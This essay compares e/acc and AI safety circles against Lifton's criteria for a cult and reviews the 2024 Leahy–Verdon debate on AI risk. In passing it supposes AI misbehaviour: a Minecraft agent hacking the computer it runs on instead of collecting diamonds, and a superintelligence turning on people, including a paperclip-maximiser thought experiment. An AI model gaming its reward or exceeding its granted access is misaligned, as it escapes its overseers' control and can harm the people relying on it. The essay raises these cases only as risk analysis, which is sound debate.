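The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed people who had been through political indoctrination in Communist China. His book *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) lists eight themes of such indoctrination. In a later essay, *Cult Formation*, he gave three marks of a cult: a charismatic leader whom members increasingly worship, coercive persuasion of the kind he had studied, and the exploitation of members by the leader and an inner circle.

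Neither side has a leader who quite fits the cult charge. An e/acc wiki calls Verdon "the primary leader of the leaderless movement", but some supporters ignore his cosmology. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, told Dodds that for him e/acc is about solving present problems. Yudkowsky has more authority among rationalists than Verdon has in e/acc, but they argue with him openly. Brennan says rationalists get off "the crazy train" at different stops, each accepting some of the community's stranger conclusions and rejecting others.

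The press called e/acc a cult early on. On 7 October 2023 The Information published a report by Margaux MacColl with a headline that, as Wikipedia lists it, began "It's a Cult". Dodds also quotes a businessman who used the word. These are opinions, and e/acc's own conduct is better evidence. Verdon has called e/acc a "meta-religion", though also "not a cult". The New Atlantis notes that technology figures put "e/acc" in their profiles as a sign of solidarity. In November 2023 hundreds of people filled a San Francisco nightclub for an e/acc party. Roose describes them in *The Automation Race* as mostly young men. Verdon's company co-sponsored the party, and the banners read "ACCELERATE OR DIE" and "COME AND TAKE IT". Verdon said in the Manifold interview that former doomers write to tell him they were "saved".

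The AI safety community has more formal rituals. Duncan describes a Secular Solstice in December 2025, when nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley music hall for songs and readings about humanity's past and uncertain future. The event had a choir of 28, and the chandeliers went out one by one. At the darkest moment the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the audience he didn't think they were going to make it. Arnold calls himself a kind of "village priest" and helps run the forum LessWrong and Lighthaven, the community's Berkeley campus.

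Here is how the two sides compare on Lifton's eight themes.

| Theme | e/acc | AI safety and rationalist circles |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling what members hear | Weak: Grimes played at the party while rejecting the movement's ideas | Mostly weak: some members share houses and employers, but Verdon gave his 2026 interview at Lighthaven |
| Claiming to serve a higher purpose | Strong: one supporter told Dodds that AI builders serve the universe's "thermodynamic will" | Partial: the Solstice gives members a shared story about saving humanity |
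| Dividing the world into pure and impure | Partial: opponents are on "the side of death", but supporters may disagree among themselves | Partial: Verdon says dissenters are cast out, while Brennan describes wide disagreement |
| Demanding confession | No sign of it | Unclear: some former participants call certain psychological workshops coercive |
| Treating doctrine as beyond question | Strong: Verdon says his morality follows from physics | Partial: some members are very sure of doom, but they publish their arguments and dispute them |
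| Using loaded language | Strong: "doomer" and "decel" dismiss a person without an argument | Weak: there is much jargon, but a term like "p(doom)", the probability of doom, invites argument about the number |
| Putting doctrine above personal experience | Partial: Verdon says suffering is not "an objective thing" in physics | Disputed: Torres says concern for future people crowds out the living, which Brennan denies |
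| Deciding who deserves to exist | Partial: Verdon expects people who refuse to accelerate to die out, but as a prediction | Weak: Yudkowsky would risk nuclear war to stop AI, but in order to keep people alive |

e/acc comes closest to Lifton's description in how it talks. It has very little hold over anyone's life. Malcolm Collins, who leads a movement for higher birth rates, went looking for allies in e/acc and told Dodds that he found no conferences, meetings or foundations. A supporter can leave by deleting five characters from a profile. Leaving the rationalist community may cost someone friends, a home and a job, so pressure to conform could do more harm there, even though the community's ideas are more open to argument.

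That leaves exploitation, where the worst evidence concerns small groups around the rationalists. Besides the workshops, Duncan mentions a splinter sect, known as the Zizians, that lived on tugboats and whose members have been linked to six deaths. It may well deserve the word "cult", but it had turned against the larger community years before most of the deaths. In 2019 police arrested four of its members during a protest at an event held by the Center for Applied Rationality, a leading rationalist organisation. The wider community should answer for how it treated vulnerable people and whether it missed warning signs. But the killings are not evidence about the thousands of people who had no part in them, or about whether a superintelligence could be controlled.

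### The word spreads in 2026

By September 2026, people with no stake in e/acc were also calling those who warn about AI a cult. Better Offline, a podcast hosted by the technology critic Ed Zitron, devoted an episode to the "AI safety cult". Verdon makes the same accusation, but Zitron is not an accelerationist and has spent years arguing that the AI industry oversells its products.

Nathalie Maréchal (2026) applies the cult label to a different group, "billionaire believers", with Elon Musk as her main example, and large technology companies that she considers in thrall to them. Her essay, *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, was published by Tech Policy Press on 17 September. In her account, they expect godlike machines, hope to upload their minds, and look forward to a successor to humankind. She says they aim to automate away human labour and autonomy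 and to replace democracy with rule by the very rich.

Much of this fits e/acc better than it fits the doomers. In the interview for Hsu's podcast, Verdon said he would "absolutely" upload himself, and he praised Musk's pitch for SpaceX as "straight up e/acc gospel". But Maréchal also draws on TESCREAL, an acronym coined by Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru for a bundle of beliefs that includes rationalism and effective altruism. She argues that the cult's beliefs lead to, among other conclusions, the conviction that AI is the most transformative technology ever. Leahy and Verdon both hold some version of that conviction, so her criticism applies to both.

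Brennan had already answered the TESCREAL argument by comparing it to a medieval peasant's view of Republicans and Democrats. The peasant would correctly notice that the two groups have much in common, such as their belief in voting, but would be wrong to conclude that they want the same things. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect AI to transform the world, but Yudkowsky wants to stop it and Andreessen wants it built as fast as possible.

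## The 2024 debate between Leahy and Verdon

Machine Learning Street Talk released the debate as a podcast on 3 February 2024. It runs for about three hours, but little of it is about AI itself. In the chapter list for MLST's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), the "AI discussion" starts after more than an hour and lasts five minutes, while institutions and regulation take up 36 minutes. For much of the rest, Leahy questioned Verdon about his principles, often using hypothetical inventions.

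Zvi Mowshowitz, who took timestamped notes on the recording, wrote that the moderator stayed almost entirely out of the debate and intervened well when he did. But a commenter on *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer's running notes on the forum LessWrong, wrote, "The moderator really should have intervened."

### How the podcast framed the two men

MLST introduced Verdon as the founder of e/acc and Leahy as "the world's second-most famous AI doomer", using a term that Leahy's opponents use as an insult. The hosts weren't taking Verdon's side, though. When MLST released more footage in April, they added a disclaimer that they considered both views "quite extreme". By MLST's timings, the debate proper starts 8 minutes and 44 seconds into the video, after a long run of highlights that Mowshowitz advised his readers to skip. Paying supporters could also hear an interview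 with Leahy and his colleague Daniel Clothiaux recorded before the debate, and one with both debaters recorded afterwards.

Leahy made the substance of his charge directly to Verdon. He called him evil, as Lavoipierre reported, and apparently also a "Fisher-Price" version of the philosopher Nick Land. According to a LessWrong commenter, Land had accepted that the death of all humans would be good, and Leahy thought Verdon's ideas led to the same conclusion but that Verdon had not followed them that far. Verdon answered the charge directly by denying that he wanted to replace humans. Neither MLST's summary nor the LessWrong notes mention him calling Leahy's side a cult in return.

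### From leaded petrol to the end of the universe

Leahy began by asking whether any technology should be banned. The conversation took fifteen minutes to move on to Leahy's first example. A viewer on LessWrong found Verdon's evasions pointless, but reports that Verdon did give a simple answer within the first hour, that some technologies possibly should be banned.

Leahy later explained on Twitter why he opens this way. He first asks whether, if AGI were dangerous, his opponent would agree that nobody should publish it for anyone to use. Some opponents say no, and arguing with them about whether AGI is dangerous is a waste of time because the answer wouldn't change their position. With those who say yes, he can move on to the facts. The method is sensible, but it needs an opponent who will answer a hypothetical question quickly. Leahy complained that spending twenty minutes on a single yes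 or no can "run out the clock".

The first test case was leaded petrol. Oil companies added lead to make engines run smoothly, and the exhaust poisoned everyone nearby, especially children. Those harmed were mostly not the buyers, so customers had little reason to switch, and governments had to force companies to remove the lead. The example is evidence against the belief that markets remove harmful products on their own. But it doesn't contradict Verdon's broader view that societies learn from their mistakes, because they did learn from this one, though it took decades.

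Leahy's next example was a disaster that would leave no chance to learn from it. In some physical theories, empty space is a false vacuum, meaning that it isn't in its lowest possible energy state. If a patch of it fell to a lower state, the change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Leahy asked what we should do if somebody worked out how to build a device that triggered this, and whether we should hide it. Anyone who agrees that the device must never be built has accepted that trial and error has a limit.

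Verdon countered with his own hypothetical, that there might be dangerous aliens. He presumably meant that holding back also has risks, since a civilisation that stops growing cannot defend itself against one that keeps growing.

The viewer complained, "For the love of god, please talk about the actual topic." A commenter replied that this was the actual topic. Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, but a black one would destroy the civilisation that drew it. The false vacuum device is an extreme example of a black ball. Both the viewer and the commenter have a point, because the example shows that a black ball would justify a ban but doesn't show that AI is one.

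### Growth against value

About forty minutes into the debate, Leahy turned to why Verdon wants growth. He argued that somebody who aims only at growth must give up everything that gets in its way. When Verdon asked how Leahy's own values could be anything other than growth, Leahy said he liked puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon asked why he liked friendship, then answered that evolution had hard-coded it into humans. Leahy replied that Verdon was mixing up "is" and "ought".

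This was Hume's guillotine again, since even if the universe tends towards growth, that alone doesn't make growth good. In the footage from the same day, Leahy also separated questions about what we can know and how we should decide from questions about what we find worth wanting, which he treated as closer to aesthetics.

The LessWrong viewer denied that Verdon had mixed anything up, and thought Leahy was throwing "fancy rationalist words" at him. On a charitable reading, Verdon may have meant that friendship exists because it helped groups survive and spread, so Leahy's values and e/acc's come from the same process. That could well be true, but the argument still fails, because people can hold a value even when it no longer serves the purpose that produced it. Evolution also gave people a taste for sugar and a readiness to hate outsiders, and we don't decide how far to indulge either by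 looking at why it evolved. Leahy is likewise free to want friendship even where it slows growth.

The objection damages Verdon's position more than it would most people's, because he claims that his morality follows from physics. Leahy never made that claim about his own values, such as liking puppies.

The viewer's better complaint was that Leahy's method would make any goal look monstrous. The goal of stopping AI, pushed to the limit, would justify human extinction, since nobody would be left to build any. A commenter answered that stopping AI is only a means for Leahy, which he can drop when it no longer serves its purpose, whereas Verdon had offered growth as the measure of what is good. This answer works if growth is Verdon's only final value.

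### Fighter jets and open source

Verdon also favours open-source technology. Shortly after the first hour, Leahy asked him whether the blueprints of the F-16 fighter jet should be open to everybody, and had to demand an answer more than once. He then asked whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be open-source. Anyone who would keep the blueprints secret needs a reason to publish an AI that can produce them. The viewer records no clear answer from Verdon to either question, and describes him as "awfully resistant to even innocuous" argumentative devices of this kind.

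A commenter who otherwise agreed with Leahy thought the F-16 was a poor example, because someone with the blueprints would still need a factory, jet fuel and a trained pilot, and any government they attacked would have more planes. Another commenter drew the distinction Leahy needed, arguing that a machine gun isn't a black ball, because a large state will have a hundred for every one a private person can get, but that a virus that spread widely before it killed might be. The virus would be cheap to make, while each patient would need extensive hospital care that often fails. The commenter added that such a virus would probably evolve to become less deadly. So the question for open-source AI is whether a capable model is more like the gun or the virus, and the debate later spent eight minutes on attack and defence.

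### What Verdon conceded about his values

Leahy and Verdon returned to the argument about growth in the second hour. Leahy said that e/acc was evidently not about maximising entropy. Verdon agreed, and said it was about maximising free energy. Leahy asked whether its supporters should then want to collapse the false vacuum.

The viewer called this bad faith, but a commenter who otherwise thought Leahy had performed very poorly defended the question. Verdon has cited the Crooks fluctuation theorem in support of his ideas. The theorem compares the probability that a process produces an amount of entropy σ with the probability that the reversed process uses up the same amount:

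P(forward, +σ) / P(reverse, −σ) = e^σ

Here σ is in units of Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces ten units of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. The exponent contains only entropy, so the ratio is the same however horrible the result would be. If someone takes their goal from this equation, it is fair to ask them about the event that would dissipate the most energy.

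Verdon added to the confusion by speaking of "maximising free energy", which is close to the opposite of what thermodynamics describes, because physical processes use free energy up. The commenter thought he should have spoken of maximising the rate at which free energy is dissipated. Leahy's question is a serious challenge to that version. But if Verdon meant the energy that a civilisation can capture and use, vacuum collapse would be a disaster, because nobody could harness any of the energy. This second meaning fits better with e/acc's stated wish to preserve life and intelligence, and it counts against Yudkowsky's diagnosis that Verdon is content as long as entropy rises faster.

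More importantly, Mowshowitz noticed that Verdon briefly but clearly admitted, at least once in the debate, that free energy and growth are not his only ultimate values. That rules out the most direct argument for the replacement charge, which is that he values only growth and so would accept our deaths if growth continued. His other values may include human survival, which makes his denial that he wants to replace people easier to believe.

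The admission helps Verdon more than it helps e/acc, whose founding text still contains no such value. It also weakens his position, because once there are several values, he can't use physics to decide how much growth to give up for the others and has to make that judgment like everyone else. He did not say what the other values were or when they would take priority over growth.

### Institutions nobody trusts

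Verdon asked how Leahy's controls would work in a world of rival countries and who could hold such power without abusing it. He warned against too much legislation and against central control by existing institutions. Mowshowitz called several of his questions excellent and said many of them lack good answers.

Leahy told Verdon, "I just don't trust our institutions," and said that civilisation can't currently handle very powerful technology. He thought it might become able to, and in the footage from that day he spoke of building institutions that are dynamic, competent and incorruptible. He also said that his main concern is the "stewardship of technology" rather than AGI, and that fifty years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons.

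Leahy and Verdon distrust the same governments but draw opposite conclusions. Leahy doesn't want a badly governed society to have dangerous machines, while Verdon objects to letting its government control them. Leahy's distrust is awkward for his own proposal, because a ban would need those governments to act together and keep their word. His best answer would be that banning the machines is easier for a government than managing them wisely, though someone would still have to enforce the ban.

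Verdon's alternative has the same weakness. He spoke at length about the freedom to choose, whether to build things or to live in the woods as a Luddite. Leahy replied that libertarians are like house cats, wholly dependent on a system they neither understand nor appreciate. The comparison is rude, but competition does need courts, property law and police, and the institutions that Verdon wants to keep weak provide them.

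In 2026 Verdon restated e/acc's old argument for variety to Hsu in computer science terms. He argued that a central authority only exploits the best method found so far, while a free market keeps exploring, with "many walkers in the landscape of ideas".

### Rolling the dice

More than two and a half hours into the debate, Leahy made his main argument, that a civilisation that keeps rolling dice, without a plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, will "eventually" roll death. He did not claim to know when this would happen or which invention would cause it, and said it might take a hundred years or a thousand. He recalled that twice during the Cold War, a single person stood between the world and a nuclear launch.

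Leahy's technical word for this was "non-ergodic". A casino can average its results over thousands of gamblers, but a gambler who loses everything is out of the game, whatever the average. Suppose each new technology carries a risk p of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving n of them is

(1 − p)^n

With a risk of one in a hundred each time, the chance of surviving a hundred draws is about 37 per cent, and of surviving five hundred it is below 1 per cent. These figures assume that the risk stays the same. If it started at 1 per cent and halved with each draw, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98 per cent. Leahy allowed for a falling risk when he spoke of removing the bad faces, but he denied that it would fall without anyone working on it.

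When Leahy spoke of better policy and better institutions, Verdon agreed that "we should do all that", but thought it was far too early. Leahy asked when the right time would be and how we would know. Verdon said only that it wasn't now, and Leahy eventually shouted, "You don't have a plan!"

The viewer took Verdon's side here, arguing that people don't need a plan today for overpopulation on Mars because they will understand the problem better when it is near. A commenter replied that if a comet had a 10 per cent chance of hitting Earth in a hundred years, nobody would ignore it for the first ninety-nine. Which comparison is better depends on how much warning AI would give, so Verdon's silence on that point is a real gap. The viewer at least named a warning sign, which was an AI trained to collect diamonds in Minecraft that instead hacks the computer it runs on.

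Verdon's stronger argument was technology's record, which optimists usually cite as evidence. One commenter reconstructed his case without the physics, arguing that nobody has drawn a "black ball", a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, since the industrial revolution, so anyone who claims that one exists should prove it. The same commenter also offered a counterargument, that technology's benefits came partly from governments that stopped mine owners from getting rich while miners lost limbs and died of lung disease. Another problem with the record is that any civilisation able to look back on its history will not yet have drawn a black ball, however many remain to be discovered.

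### The question they didn't reach

The remaining question, on which Leahy's case depends, was whether superintelligent AI would turn on people. Two months earlier, readers of Mowshowitz's *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023) had argued about this in terms of the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. One reader rejected the thesis and expected advanced AIs to care about other minds.

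Another replied with a thought experiment in which every superintelligence is kind. Someone puts one inside a simulation and, at each step, asks it to predict what an imaginary AI that wanted only paperclips would do in a given situation. They carry out the prediction in the real world and wipe the kind AI's memory so that it never finds out. The whole system behaves like a ruthless paperclip maker, although the intelligent part of it is good.

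If the experiment works, dangerous superintelligence is at least possible. But the experiment provides little evidence about what ordinary training would produce, which is what Leahy and Verdon needed to discuss. Another reader suggested that systems with fixed final goals might lose out to systems that treat every goal as a means to something else. The reply was that this would hardly matter to us, since an AI that pursues a harmful goal competently enough is dangerous whether or not the goal is final.

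### Who came out of it well

Mowshowitz thought the debate was a good discussion and says the debaters did too. He described three versions of Verdon. Mowshowitz would gladly work with the first, who shared much of Leahy's view of the world. The second got carried away with physics metaphors and made claims that were much too strong. The third, who is abusive on Twitter, did not appear in the debate.

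His main criticism is that Verdon kept moving between the first two, a motte-and-bailey in which a person defends a modest claim when challenged and returns to a bolder one afterwards. Verdon would say that "all we are saying is" some reasonable thing, then claim much more within a few minutes. The debaters themselves used the phrase "bait and switch". Verdon's statements about growth fit the pattern, since he treated it as the measure of the good in one exchange and as one value among several in another. Still, three hours of hostile questions would make most people inconsistent, and Verdon may not have settled what he thinks.

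Mowshowitz sides with Leahy on AI risk, and in his earlier post he wrote that Verdon supports actions that Mowshowitz expects to kill everyone. A reader of that post accused him of a "great deal of incuriosity" about what Verdon believes. His praise for Verdon's civility therefore carries more weight than his complaint about Verdon's shifting positions.

The LessWrong viewer, who is closer to e/acc in practice, was kinder to Verdon. The viewer suspected that Verdon had come in good faith but without a plan, while Leahy wanted an easy win and a "character assassination". The viewer thought that both performed poorly, but that Leahy had embarrassed the AI safety movement. The first commenter to reply thought Leahy was "just correct about everything he said, full stop".

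Leahy's manner worried several people who share his fears. One wrote that Verdon "won the debate, even though his arguments sucked", because he was much better at working an audience. This commenter wanted Leahy to stop doing such debates until someone more qualified could take over, and Yoshua Bengio was the first name suggested. Others on LessWrong disliked Leahy's taste for culture war and feared that it would make the subject a matter of tribal politics. These few reactions come from a forum where most members already believed in the danger, so they don't show which man persuaded more listeners.

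### The accusation of violence

The third Verdon returned soon afterwards. He complained on Twitter that Leahy had been grandstanding, and then accused him of calling for violence.

In the passage he had in mind, Leahy was arguing that every society limits competition. Companies may undercut one another, but they may not kill one another's staff, and the state's monopoly on force is ultimately what stops them. Mowshowitz reads the passage as an ordinary statement of the social contract, in which people give up violence to settle their disputes with words. The argument made good sense in the debate, since anyone who praises free competition but accepts the law against murder already agrees that competition needs limits.

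Leahy phrased the point badly. A commenter on *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* who agreed with Leahy on nearly everything was embarrassed by what seems to be the same passage, a "headshot comment" that could be taken as a veiled death threat against Verdon. The commenter did not believe Leahy meant it that way. Mowshowitz also called the remark a mistake, but he did not read it as a threat or as a call for anyone else to commit violence.

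Verdon's own behaviour best supports Mowshowitz's reading. When he heard the remark in context, he pointed out that it was a mistake and showed no real alarm. He made the accusation only later, on Twitter, where mocking his opponents was already a habit. In a March 2023 conversation that diyhpl.us transcribed, another speaker had asked for "slightly less dunking" on Yudkowsky to protect people's mental health.
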